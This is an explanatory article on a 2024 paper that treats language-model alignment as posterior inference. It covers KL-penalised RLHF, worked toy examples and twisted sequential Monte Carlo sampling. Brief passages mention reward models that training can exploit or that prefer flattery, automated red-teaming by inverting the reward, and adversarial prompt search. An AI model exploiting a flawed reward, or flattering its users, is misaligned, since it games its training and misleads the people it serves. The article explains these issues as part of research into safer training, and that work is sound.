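# Alireza Makhzani on language model alignment as posterior inference

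## The 2024 paper and the common form it gives to alignment tasks

Alireza Makhzani is a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an artificial intelligence research centre in the same city. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2024), he and three co-authors discuss how to steer language models, the systems behind chatbots, toward text that people want. They argue that many steering techniques share one mathematical aim, whether their purpose is safety or capability. Each technique starts from the text that a model would produce anyway, then makes some responses more likely and others less likely according to a score for the finished response. Much of alignment then consists of drawing samples from the reweighted distribution, a kind of problem that statisticians call posterior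 inference.

Stephen Zhao and Rob Brekelmans are the paper's joint first authors, and Makhzani and Roger Grosse are its joint senior authors. It appeared in July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna, where it won a Best Paper award. This was one of four given to papers with authors from Makhzani's institute, the Vector Institute, according to its *Vector researchers are presenting more than 50 papers at ICML 2024* (2024). Makhzani received his doctorate from Toronto in 2017, and an undated Vector Institute profile lists him as an adjunct professor of electrical and computer engineering. He had funding from the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program when the paper came out, but he is not on the 2026 list of chairs from CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Most of his research is on generative models, data compression and optimisation. ML Anthology's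 index entry *Makhzani, Alireza* lists 22 publications up to 2024, and this is the only one with language models in its title. His view of alignment comes from this joint paper, so the arguments below are credited to all four authors.

### Responses, rewards and Bayes' rule

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a distribution over complete responses to a prompt. The pretrained model, before any steering, is called the base model, and p0(s) is the probability that it produces the response s.

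In a toy example, a model produces responses two tokens long. The first token is A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2. The second token is y with probability 0.05 after A and 0.5 after B, and otherwise it is x. The four possible responses are therefore Ax with probability 0.76, Ay with 0.04, Bx with 0.10 and By with 0.10.

The best-known way to steer a real model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model that gives any complete response a number, called the reward. They then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. Training for reward alone can push the model toward strange text that scores well, so developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the base model.

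The penalty is normally a KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For two distributions q and p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(s) log [ q(s) / p(s) ],

where the sum runs over all responses. This is the average, over samples from q, of how much more likely q makes them than p does, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because KL(q ‖ p) and KL(p ‖ q) usually differ, sometimes drastically.

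The last idea needed is Bayes' rule. Suppose someone runs the toy model and reveals only that the second token was y, and we want to know whether the first was A or B. The prior, which is the probability before we learn this, is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The likelihood, which is the probability of y given the first token, is 0.05 for A and 0.5 for B. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.04 for A and 0.10 for B. Dividing each by their sum, 0.14, gives the posterior, which is 0.286 for A and 0.714 for B. B is now more probable because y is ten times as likely after B as after A, which outweighs A being four times as probable at the start.

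### The target distribution

Zhao and colleagues keep this arithmetic and widen what can stand in for the likelihood. The base model is the prior. In place of a likelihood they put a potential, φ(s), which can be any non-negative score on a complete response. The distribution to aim at, the target distribution, is

σ(s) = p0(s) φ(s) / Z, with Z = Σ p0(s) φ(s).

The number Z, the partition function, rescales the products so that they sum to one.

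The simplest demand on the toy model is that every response must end in y. The potential is then 1 for Ay and By and 0 for Ax and Bx, which drop out. Z is 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14, so the target gives Ay probability 0.286 and By 0.714. These are the same numbers as in the guessing game above, because asking which responses to give when y is required is the same as asking which responses lie behind an observed y. The demand doesn't change the relative probabilities of the responses it allows, so By is still two and a half times as likely as Ay, as in the base model.

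This example also shows how asymmetric KL divergence can be. KL(σ ‖ p0) is −log 0.14, or about 1.97 with natural logarithms, while KL(p0 ‖ σ) is infinite because the base model puts 86% of its probability on responses that have zero probability under the target.

When φ is a probability, σ is literally a posterior. If a judge approves each response s with probability φ(s), σ is the distribution of the approved responses. Many useful potentials are larger than 1 and so cannot be probabilities. If φ has a largest value, dividing by it turns φ into a probability and leaves σ unchanged, because Z shrinks by the same factor. Zhao and colleagues point out that this does not make sampling any easier, since finding the largest value is also a hard search problem.

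The formula takes φ as given. If a reward model has learned to prefer flattery, the target distribution will put more weight on flattering responses, and even a perfect sampler will reproduce that bias. The target is also limited to responses the base model can already produce, because a response with p0(s) = 0 has σ(s) = 0 under any potential.

In the toy model, Z is a sum of four terms. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of only 20 tokens, the sum has about 10^94 terms, and each may require running a separate reward model or classifier. Z also has to be computed separately for each prompt. Comparing the probabilities of two finished responses under σ does not require Z, because it cancels in the ratio of their p0(s)φ(s) values. Generating a response is harder, because the tokens come in order while the potential applies only at the end.

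In the toy model, choosing the first token as usual and then forbidding x at the second step would make every response end in y, but 80% of responses would be Ay, compared with 28.6% under the target. To match the target, the first token must be B with probability 0.714, and calculating that requires the probability that each first token leads to a y. In a real model, this means summing over every possible way of finishing the response, at every step. The paper's solution is to learn estimates of those sums, which it calls twist functions.

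When a response either meets a requirement or fails it, a simpler exact method is to draw responses from the base model and discard the failures. Z is then the share of base-model responses that pass. The toy model needs about seven draws per success. The method is impractical for rare properties. In one of the paper's tests, on toxic stories, a single success could take hundreds of thousands of draws. An estimate of Z is therefore useful even when Z can't be computed exactly. The 2024 paper's upper and lower bounds on log Z adapt a method that Makhzani published with Brekelmans, Grosse and others in 2022.

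### One formula, many tasks

The case for treating all this as one problem rests on how many tasks fit the formula. Zhao and colleagues collect them in an appendix. The main entries differ only in the potential:

| Kind of target | Potential φ(s) | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | exp(βr(s)), where r is the reward | RLHF; with a minus sign, a search for bad outputs |
| Classifier | p(c given s)^β, the probability that s belongs to class c | Sentiment, star ratings, toxicity |
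| Indicator | 1 if s is in a permitted set, otherwise 0 | Required words, rhyme, answers that pass a checker |
| Continuation | p0(given later text, after s)^β | Filling a gap in a text |
| Distributional | exp(λ·f(s)), with λ chosen to bring the average of f to a set value | Controlling how often a feature appears across many responses |

In the first row, β sets how much the reward counts. If one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by e^β. RLHF with a KL penalty has exactly this target, as the paper notes, citing earlier work by Korbak, Perez and Buckley. Reversing the sign of the reward gives the target for automated red-teaming, in which testers try to bring out a model's worst behaviour so that developers can correct it.

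The continuation row covers infilling. The text after the gap is fixed, the model must fill the gap, and the potential is the probability that the base model would write the fixed text next. The guessing game with the toy model was a small example of this. As β grows very large, the prior loses its influence, and only gap text that makes the fixed text as probable as possible is favored, however odd it is. Zhao and colleagues compare this limit to the search for adversarial prompts, which attackers design to make a model give a particular answer.

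The appendix has further entries that extend the scheme slightly. One raises the base model's probability for the whole response to a power, which favours responses that are already likely under the model. Others apply potentials to partial text, such as a rule that each word must have a certain length. Such rules are easier to work with because a sampler can check them as it generates the text.

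Unlike the reward and classifier rows, the indicator is a hard constraint. It gives a forbidden response probability zero, however likely that response is under the base model. Rewards and classifier scores are normally soft preferences, which the target weighs against the prior. Suppose a classifier rates a toy response as polite with probability 0.9 if it ends in y and 0.1 if it ends in x. With β = 1, the target still ends in x about 41% of the time, because x was so common under the base model. With β = 2 the figure falls to 7%, and it approaches zero as β increases further but never reaches it at any finite β. This matters for safety because a developer who wants a kind of output never to appear needs the indicator. The developer also needs a reliable test for membership in the permitted set, which is hard to build for a property like "harmless".

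All of these targets apply to responses one by one. The distributional row covers conditions on the average over many responses, which no single response can meet or break. For example, a developer might want half of the scientists in a model's invented biographies to be women. Many distributions meet such a condition, so the paper uses the one that changes the base model least, meaning the distribution q with the smallest KL(q ‖ p0). It has the exponential form in the table.

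For the toy model, let the condition be that half of all responses end in y. The solution multiplies the probabilities of Ay and By by 0.86/0.14, or about 6.14, and then rescales. The result is closer to the base model than the hard constraint was, with a KL divergence of 0.37 where the hard constraint had 1.97. The four distributions side by side:

| Response | Base model | Final y required | Classifier, β = 1 | Half end in y on average |
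|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.76 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.442 |
| Ay | 0.04 | 0.286 | 0.170 | 0.143 |
| Bx | 0.10 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.058 |
| By | 0.10 | 0.714 | 0.425 | 0.357 |

The exponential in the distributional row is the same function as in the reward row, with f replacing r and λ replacing β. In RLHF a developer picks β, which determines the average reward, whereas with a distributional constraint the developer picks the average of f and solves for λ. A soft preference about single responses is thus also a constraint on the whole distribution, because the reward target for a given β is the distribution closest to the base model, measured by KL(q ‖ p0), among all those with the same average reward.

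## Why reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to Bayesian inference

KL penalties were in wide use before most practitioners had a clear account of their purpose. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that training for reward alone collapses a language model onto its best-scoring responses, and that training for reward minus the penalty prevents this by fitting the model to a posterior, with the base model as the prior. Zhao and colleagues build on this account.

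### What reward alone does to a model

Without a penalty, training maximises the average reward Σ q(s) r(s), where q is the distribution of the model in training. If one response has a higher reward than all the others, moving probability to it from any other response raises the average, so the optimal model produces only that response. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any distribution over them is optimal. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and cite reports of milder forms, such as repetitive or less fluent text, from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. A better reward or a more thorough search would not prevent collapse, because the collapsed model is the optimum.

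Whether collapse is a fault depends on the task. Someone who wants the shortest route through a maze wants one answer, and a developer who wants variety could include it in the reward. Korbak and colleagues partly answer this in a footnote on tasks like translation, where the user needs only one good output. They point out that a model that keeps a full distribution still gives a usable measure of its uncertainty, and that its single most probable output is often poor. This is a reason to keep some spread, though not necessarily the base model's.

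A stronger reason to stay near the base model is that the reward is only a proxy for what people want. Reward models make errors that training can exploit, and the people who supply the comparisons often disagree. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. If the trained model produces only text that the base model might plausibly have written, the reward model needs to be accurate only on such text. The penalty therefore limits how far a wrong reward can move the model, though it can't correct the reward itself.

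### The identity

With the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

J(q) = Σ q(s) r(s) − (1/β) KL(q ‖ p0).

In φ = exp(βr), β multiplies the reward, as in Zhao and colleagues' paper, so the KL penalty has weight 1/β. Korbak and colleagues, like most of the reinforcement learning literature, use β for the weight itself. A β of 0.04 in their notation is therefore a β of 25 in the formulas below.

The derivation takes a few lines. Multiply by β and write out the KL divergence:

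βJ(q) = Σ q(s) [ βr(s) − log q(s) + log p0(s) ].

Since βr(s) is the logarithm of exp(βr(s)), the three terms combine into one:

βJ(q) = Σ q(s) log [ p0(s) exp(βr(s)) / q(s) ].

The numerator is the base probability times the potential, which equals Zσ(s) by the definition of the target distribution:

βJ(q) = Σ q(s) log [ Z σ(s) / q(s) ].

The probabilities q(s) sum to one, so log Z comes out of the sum, and what remains is a KL divergence with its sign reversed:

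J(q) = (1/β) [ log Z − KL(q ‖ σ) ].

Since log Z does not depend on the model q, J is highest where KL(q ‖ σ) is zero, which happens only at q = σ. This divergence is easy to confuse with the penalty, KL(q ‖ p0). The penalty measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, while KL(q ‖ σ) measures how far it is from the target.

When statisticians can't sample from a posterior, they often use variational inference, which means taking a family of distributions they can sample from and adjusting its parameters to minimise the KL divergence to the posterior. KL-regularised reinforcement learning is an instance of this, with the network's weights as the parameters. The identity also shows that βJ(q) can never exceed log Z. If the potential is a likelihood, Z is the probability of the evidence, and βJ(q) is the evidence lower bound.

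### The toy model under a penalty

The toy model gets a reward of 1 for a response that ends in y and 0 otherwise. Setting β to ln 10, or about 2.30, makes the penalty's weight 0.434. The potential is then 10 for Ay and By and 1 for Ax and Bx, so Z = 0.86 + 10 × 0.14 = 2.26. The target distribution assigns probabilities of 0.336 to Ax, 0.177 to Ay, 0.044 to Bx and 0.442 to By. The table compares this distribution with some alternatives.

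| Distribution q | Average reward | KL(q ‖ p0) | Objective J(q) | KL(q ‖ σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.493 |
| Target σ | 0.619 | 0.611 | 0.354 | 0 |
| Hard-constraint posterior (Ay 0.286, By 0.714) | 1 | 1.966 | 0.146 | 0.479 |
| By only | 1 | 2.303 | 0 | 0.815 |
| Ay only | 1 | 3.219 | −0.398 | 1.732 |

The last three rows have a perfect average reward, but their objectives are well below the target's. The penalty on By alone exactly cancels its reward. Each objective equals 0.354 minus 0.434 times the value in the last column, as the identity implies.

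Ay and By have the same reward, so their probabilities stay in the base model's ratio of two to five at every β. As the penalty shrinks and β grows, only their combined share increases, from 62% at β = ln 10 to 94% at ln 100 and 99.4% at ln 1000. In the limit, the target becomes the hard-constraint posterior. But with no penalty, every mix of Ay and By has an average reward of 1, so Ay alone is as good as the posterior.

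Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the general version for rewards of 0 and 1. As the penalty approaches zero, the target approaches the base model restricted to passing responses, which is the closest to the base model of all distributions that always pass. But its advantage in the objective over those other distributions also shrinks. In the toy model with a penalty weight of 0.01, the objective is 0.980 for the posterior and 0.977 for By alone, a difference that training noise could easily hide.

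Korbak and colleagues admit that their view gives little guidance on settings such as the penalty's weight. For pass-or-fail rewards, Dymetman suggests choosing what share of responses should pass, then solving for the weight. For 90% of the toy model's responses to end in y, e^β must be 9 × 0.86/0.14, or about 55, which gives a weight of about 0.25. If half of the base model's responses already ended in y, the weight would be about 0.45. Using the same weight with a different base model can therefore set a quite different target.

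### When the posterior is literal

The toy potential of 10 is too large to be a likelihood. Korbak and colleagues avoid this problem in their appendix by assuming that rewards are never positive, so exp(r) lies between 0 and 1. They define an "optimality variable" that equals 1 with probability exp(r(s)) when the response is s. The target for β = 1 is the distribution of responses given that this variable equals 1.

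Sometimes the variable stands for a real event. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the distribution of the base model's texts given that they are inoffensive. In other cases the variable is a mathematical device. Dividing the toy potential by 10 leaves σ unchanged and turns the potential into the approval rate of an imaginary judge, who approves every response ending in y and one in ten of the rest. The figure of one in ten comes from the developer's choice of β, so the "evidence" restates how much the developer cares about the reward. With β = ln 100, the figure would be one in a hundred.

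Korbak's later wording has the same difficulty. In the 2022 paper, the evidence is the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) revises this to the assumption that the model optimally trades reward against fit to the prior. The revision is more accurate, since σ does not maximise reward, but it is further from anything a person could observe.

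The distinction matters for a safety proposal that depends on knowing what a model has been conditioned on. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider using language models purely as predictors, which people would steer by choosing the condition under which the model predicts. A reward of 1 whenever a cat is in a camera's frame corresponds to a clear condition, but a reward for how beautiful people find the picture is ambiguous, because it might amount to conditioning on a more beautiful world or on someone who wants to please the rater. They suggest asking people how probable it is that an output has some definite property and using the logarithm of the answer as the reward, which in effect makes the optimality variable a real event.

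### Choosing the target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it splits alignment into modelling and inference. Modelling means choosing σ, the distribution that describes the wanted behaviour, and inference means approximating σ or sampling from it. Their example is a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave as before. The potential is 0 for a response that contains a curse and 1 for any other (the paper and Korbak's thesis both print these values the wrong way round). Once the potential is defined, a developer can carry out inference by fine-tuning a model toward σ, or by leaving the base model unchanged and redrawing whenever it curses.

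Separating the choice of target from its approximation helps to diagnose failures. The toy target requires responses to end in y. If people dislike such responses, the target was a mistake, and better sampling will only produce more of them. If the target was right but the system gives Ay 80% of the time instead of 28.6%, the approximation is at fault.

Korbak thinks modelling is more neglected than inference. In a forum comment collected on the page *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, he wrote that people rarely consider the target as something that "can be written down and analysed", and that designing good targets can be work specific to alignment. By that standard, Makhzani and his co-authors work mostly on the less neglected job, since their new methods are all for inference.

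In their 2022 paper, Korbak and colleagues also question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. Treating the penalised objective as reward maximisation requires a modified reward, r(s) + (1/β)(log p0(s) − log q(s)), which depends on the model in training and changes with every update. Nothing in reinforcement learning explains why anyone would choose this reward. They also point out that reinforcement learning degenerates without the KL term, whereas generative distributional control, which minimises KL(σ ‖ q) and isn't reinforcement learning, does about as well as reinforcement learning with the term. They conclude that RLHF works because it minimises the divergence.

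### Training that stops early or drops the penalty

The identity specifies the optimum, but it does not describe how training approaches it or guarantee that training reaches it. In RLHF experiments at Anthropic, average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(q ‖ p0) throughout training, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues acknowledge they can't explain. The formula for σ partly explains it. If rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation d, the target for a given β has an average reward higher by βd² and a KL divergence from the base model of β²d²/2, so the gain is exactly proportional to the square root of the divergence. This relation holds across targets with different values of β, but why the partly trained models in a single run should also follow it remains unexplained.

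Hubinger and colleagues raise a more practical doubt. In experiments by Leo Gao and others, an explicit KL penalty made little difference compared with stopping training once the model had moved a set distance from the base model. At the same KL divergence, models trained with the penalty scored higher on the proxy reward but not on the true reward. Hubinger and colleagues don't believe the formal result covers early stopping, though they suspect the difference may be small in practice. If so, the penalty's usefulness in RLHF is weak evidence for the Bayesian account, because a cruder way of keeping the model near its starting point works about as well.

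The penalty is also weaker in newer kinds of training, where models learn from mathematics, code and other tasks whose answers a program can check. The penalised objective is still the standard way to state the method, as in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), but the weights are small. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value. At that weight, the toy target would end in x less than once in ten billion responses, so the target is practically the same as under the hard constraint.

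Many recipes have no KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert reports that the penalty is disappearing from the training of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. He and his co-authors tried a small penalty for *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they set its weight to zero. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which follows the same recipe for coding agents, also lists a KL coefficient of zero.

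Other groups have found a use for the penalty early in training. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a model learned to write database queries. Without a penalty, its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and its accuracy soon levelled off. With a weight of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that, accuracy kept rising for much longer. In the mathematics training of *PrAg-PO* (2026), a larger weight of 0.04 delayed collapse but held accuracy down. Such mixed results may depend on the base model. According to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), the penalty preserves useful variety if the base model is already capable, but holds back learning if it is weak.

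None of these penalty-free runs is variational inference in Korbak's sense because, as Lambert also notes, the identity holds only when the objective includes the penalty. A schedule that reduces the penalty to zero does not target a posterior either, since the penalty restrains the model early in training but is gone by the end. Many current recipes instead limit how far the model may drift from the version that generated its samples, which controls the size of each step without specifying a target distribution.

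These runs also weaken part of the case against reinforcement learning, because they show that training without a KL penalty does not have to end in degenerate text. Lambert shows a penalty-free run of about a million episodes in which the reward climbs while the divergence from the base model rises and then fluctuates, a pattern he calls healthy. He argues that checkable rewards are harder to exploit than reward models, and that a model learning from its own samples tends to find solutions near its starting point even without a penalty. Korbak and colleagues were still right about the optimum, and loss of variety remains a common complaint.

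Keeping a small penalty does not guarantee that training reaches the posterior. Dymetman demonstrates this with a model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a response passes if its last token matches its first. The trained model picks each token based only on the previous one, so it can't represent the posterior, which spreads over nine passing responses. With a penalty weight of 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three responses that repeat a single token three times. With a weight of 0.1, it put 97% on just one response. Other models with the same limitation came almost twice as close to the posterior, but optimising the penalised objective did not lead to them. Dymetman treats the extension to real language models as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

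Zhao and colleagues adopt the Bayesian reading of RLHF and classify PPO, the algorithm most often used for it, as variational inference. They add that a target need not come from a reinforcement learning objective. Such targets can still be expressed as rewards, because any positive potential φ can be written as exp(βr) with r = (1/β) log φ, and an indicator only requires a reward of minus infinity for forbidden responses. Starting from the target therefore adds more to the choice of methods than to the range of targets. A developer can sample from the target σ without retraining the base model, minimise a different divergence, or measure how close an existing model comes to σ. A developer who trains without a penalty can still use σ as a standard of comparison, although the training no longer aims at it.

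## How twisted sequential Monte Carlo samples from the target

Because the potential scores only finished responses, forbidding x at the toy model's second token gives Ay 80% of the time instead of the target's 28.6%. Rescaling causes the error. After B, the base model gives y a probability of 50%, so removing x and rescaling doubles it. After A, y has a probability of only 5%, so the same operation multiplies it by 20. Ay therefore gains ten times as much as By, though the target keeps their original ratio. Milder interventions cause the same kind of error. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) discusses low-temperature sampling, which raises each token's probability to a power and rescales at every step. In general this differs from raising the whole response's probability to that power, because the rescaling factors vary with the text so far. With a power of 2, the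 toy model starts with A 94.1% of the time under the token-by-token method and 96.7% under the whole-response version.

Correct generation requires every step to use information about the end of the response. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance*, an undated essay on Brekelmans's website, calls this information a "backward message". In Zhao and colleagues' paper, twist functions provide it.

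### The optimal twist

Write u for a partial response. Its optimal twist is

ψ*(u) = Σ p0(rest | u) φ(u, rest),

where the sum runs over every way of finishing the response. This is the potential that the base model would earn on average if it continued from u. In the toy model, ψ*(A) = 0.05 and ψ*(B) = 0.5, the probabilities of a final y.

We get the first-token probabilities under the target by multiplying each opening's base probability by its twist and rescaling. This is the Bayes' rule calculation from the guessing game, and it gives 0.286 for A and 0.714 for B. At every length, rescaling p0(u)ψ*(u) gives the distribution of partial responses under the target. Rescaling also cancels any constant that multiplies all the twists at one length, so the first-token probabilities depend on the twists only through the ratio of ψ*(B) to ψ*(A), which is ten to one here.

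Twists at successive lengths obey a recursion,

ψ*(u) = Σ p0(v | u) ψ*(u, v),

where v runs over the possible next tokens and φ takes the place of ψ* once the response is complete. The twist of a partial response is thus the average of the twists one token later. For the empty response, the average is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14, which is the partition function Z.

In a real model the sum has far too many terms to compute. A simple way to estimate it is to let the base model finish the partial response several times, called rollouts, and average the potentials. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes the drawback for discrete diffusion models, which refine a whole sequence over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. More rollouts give a better estimate, but generation time grows in proportion. With only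 16 rollouts from A in the toy model, there is a 44% chance that none ends in y, in which case the estimated twist is zero and the sampler discards every response that starts with A. The diffusion paper, like Zhao and colleagues, instead trains a network to predict the twist directly.

### Propose, weight, resample

Twists are most useful inside a sampler that can correct their errors. The simplest such sampler, importance sampling, draws complete responses from a proposal q, a distribution that is easy to sample from. It gives each response s an importance weight, p0(s)φ(s)/q(s), then picks one response with probability proportional to its weight. If the proposal is the toy base model, the weight is 1 for a response that ends in y and 0 otherwise. With ten draws, there is a 22% chance that every weight is zero, which leaves the sampler with no response to pick.

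Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies weights before the responses are complete. It maintains K partial responses, called particles, and repeats three steps for each token:

1. Extend each particle u by a token v drawn from the proposal q(v | u).
2. Give the extended particle the weight [p0(v | u)/q(v | u)] × [ψ(u, v)/ψ(u)]. The twist of the empty response is set to 1, and at the last token the true potential φ(u, v) replaces ψ(u, v).
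3. Draw K new particles from the current K, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Promising particles may appear several times and others vanish.

After the last token, the sampler skips the third step and returns one finished response, drawn in proportion to the final weights.

With ten particles, the base model as proposal and the exact twists, the first step produces eight A's and two B's on average. Each A has weight 0.05 and each B has weight 0.5, so in a run with exactly those counts, the weights total 0.4 for the A's and 1.0 for the B's. Each new particle is then a B with probability 1.0/1.4 = 0.714, which matches the target. The average weight is 1.4/10 = 0.14, which is again Z. In other runs the first step produces a different mix, so the match is only approximate.

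The base model also proposes the second token, so many particles still end in x and get weight zero. The sequence By has a final weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and Ay has 1/0.05 = 20. Ay's larger weight compensates for how rarely the base model writes y after A, but a single Ay can then outweigh all the other particles combined. Resampling after the first token reduces the chance that all ten particles end with weight zero from 22% to about 8%. Most of the remaining risk comes from runs in which the first step produces no B, since resampling can only copy existing particles.

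Because of this limitation, some samplers do not resample at every token. They first compute the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which measures how many equally weighted particles the set is equivalent to. A common rule is to resample when it falls below half the number of particles. For eight A's and two B's it is 3.8 out of ten, so a sampler following this rule would resample.

### Putting the twist into the proposal

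Proposing tokens from the base model and correcting afterwards is wasteful when the twist already indicates which tokens lead somewhere useful. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for given twists, the proposal

q(v | u) ∝ p0(v | u) ψ(u, v)

minimises the variance of the weights at each step. They call it the twist-induced proposal. With exact twists in the toy model, it picks A with probability 0.286 and B with 0.714, then always picks y. Each particle has weight 0.14 after the first token and 1 after the second. All weights are equal, so resampling has nothing to correct, and even a single particle is an exact sample from the target. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same result for diffusion models.

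Computing this proposal requires a twist value for every token in the vocabulary. This is practical if the twist network outputs all the values in one pass, as a language model does with next-token probabilities. The last token is harder because the true potential φ may come from a separate reward model, which would have to score tens of thousands of candidate endings. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a learned approximation of φ to propose the last token, and compute the true φ only for the K finished responses.

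### What happens when the twists are wrong

Learned twists are never exact. The sampler still estimates Z without bias, whatever the twists are, provided that the proposal can produce every response to which the target gives positive probability. The estimate is the average weight at each step, multiplied over all the steps, and

Z = E[ ∏ (1/K) Σ w ],

where the sum runs over the K particles, the product over every token including the last, and the expectation over repeated runs. The reason is easiest to see for a single particle. Each step multiplies by the new twist and divides by the old one, so all the intermediate twists cancel and only p0(s)φ(s)/q(s) remains. The table shows the toy weights for three settings. In the last, someone has swapped the two twists by mistake, so that ψ(A) = 0.5 and ψ(B) = 0.05.

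| Proposal and twists | Weight of A | Weight of B | Final weight of Ay | Final weight of By |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, exact twists | 0.05 | 0.5 | 20 | 2 |
| Twist-induced, exact twists | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| Base model, swapped twists | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 | 20 |

With the swapped twists, a run that starts with eight A's and two B's has an average first weight of 0.41, almost three times the correct value, and each new particle has only a 2.4% chance of being a B. In 78% of such runs no B survives, so the only response that can pass is Ay, and the estimate of Z is usually far too low and often zero. In the rare runs where a B survives and ends in y, the estimate is at least 0.82. Over many runs, the estimates average out to exactly 0.14.

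That average is of little help to a developer who runs the sampler once. The estimate of Z is unbiased, but the distribution of the returned response only approaches the target as K grows. With swapped twists and ten particles, that distribution is still far from the target, and the sampler might do better with no twists at all.

### Learning twists by contrast

Zhao and colleagues propose contrastive twist learning (CTL) to train the twist network. At each length t, the current twists define a distribution π_t over partial responses, proportional to p0(u)ψ(u). Let σ_t be the true distribution of the first t tokens under the target. CTL minimises

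L = Σ KL(σ_t ‖ π_t),

summed over all lengths. This direction of the KL divergence imposes a heavy cost if π_t gives little probability to an opening that is common under the target. An early error of that kind is the most harmful, because a sampler that drops a good opening can't recover it. KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the other direction.

To see how training works, write log π_t(u) as log p0(u) + log ψ(u) minus the logarithm of a normalising constant. The base model is fixed, so only the last two terms change during training, and the derivative of the log constant is itself an average over π_t. The step that reduces L is therefore

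Σ { E_σ[∇ log ψ(u)] − E_π[∇ log ψ(u)] },

where the first average is over openings from σ_t, called positive samples, and the second is over openings from π_t, called negative samples. The first term raises the twists of openings that occur under the target, and the second lowers the twists of openings that the current approximation produces.

If the twists in the toy example start out equal, B makes up 71.4% of the positive samples and 20% of the negative ones, so training raises ψ(B) and lowers ψ(A). The positive and negative terms balance when ψ(B) is ten times ψ(A), which is the correct ratio.

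Negative samples are relatively easy to approximate: draw partial responses from the base model or the twist-induced proposal, and reweight them using the current twists. Positive samples are harder, since producing them is the problem that the twists are supposed to solve. Zhao and colleagues use several sources:

- If the potential is an indicator or a probability, a developer can keep each base-model response with probability φ, which gives exact but possibly very rare samples.
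- If the target is conditioned on an observation that the developer can simulate, the order can be reversed. For infilling, the base model writes a longer text, and the developer treats its last part as the fixed continuation. The text before it is then an exact sample from the posterior for that continuation.
- Otherwise, the current sampler generates K complete responses and weights them by the true potential. Cutting those responses short gives approximate positive samples at every length.

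The last option is circular, but it can improve itself because better twists produce better positive samples. Under a hard constraint, it can't start if none of the K responses passes, because there are no positive samples to learn from. Using a classifier's probability instead makes this failure less likely, since even poor responses differ slightly in score.

Other methods learn the same function differently. FUDGE, by Kevin Yang and Dan Klein, trains a classifier to predict from a partial response whether the finished one will have a given property. The classifier must be trained on the base model's completions, and if the property is rare, almost all of them will lack it. SIXO, by Dieterich Lawson and others, trains a classifier to distinguish partial responses drawn from the target from those drawn from the base model. This works because the optimal twist is proportional to the ratio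 of a partial response's probability under the target to its probability under the base model. Another approach, from reinforcement learning, directly penalises violations of the recursion.

### Twists as values

When φ = exp(βr), the twist corresponds to a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

ψ(u) = exp(βQ(u)), or Q(u) = (1/β) log ψ(u).

Q is the soft value of having chosen the latest token in u. Taking logarithms turns the recursion for twists into the soft Bellman equation, which relates the value of one step to the values of the next. In actor–critic methods, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how well they will turn out. Here the proposal corresponds to the actor and the twist to the critic.

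With a reward of 1 for a final y and β = ln 10, the toy twists are 1.45 for A and 5.5 for B, so the soft values are 0.161 and 0.740. These are higher than the base model's expected rewards of 0.05 and 0.5 because averaging exp(βr) before taking the logarithm gives extra weight to good outcomes. The soft value of the empty response is (1/β) log Z = 0.354, which is the highest penalised objective that any model can reach in this example.

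Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this correspondence, much of the method already exists in reinforcement learning. Their probabilistic version adds resampling by importance weights, contrastive training, and targets defined without a reward. It also shows how other ways of using a critic depart from the target.

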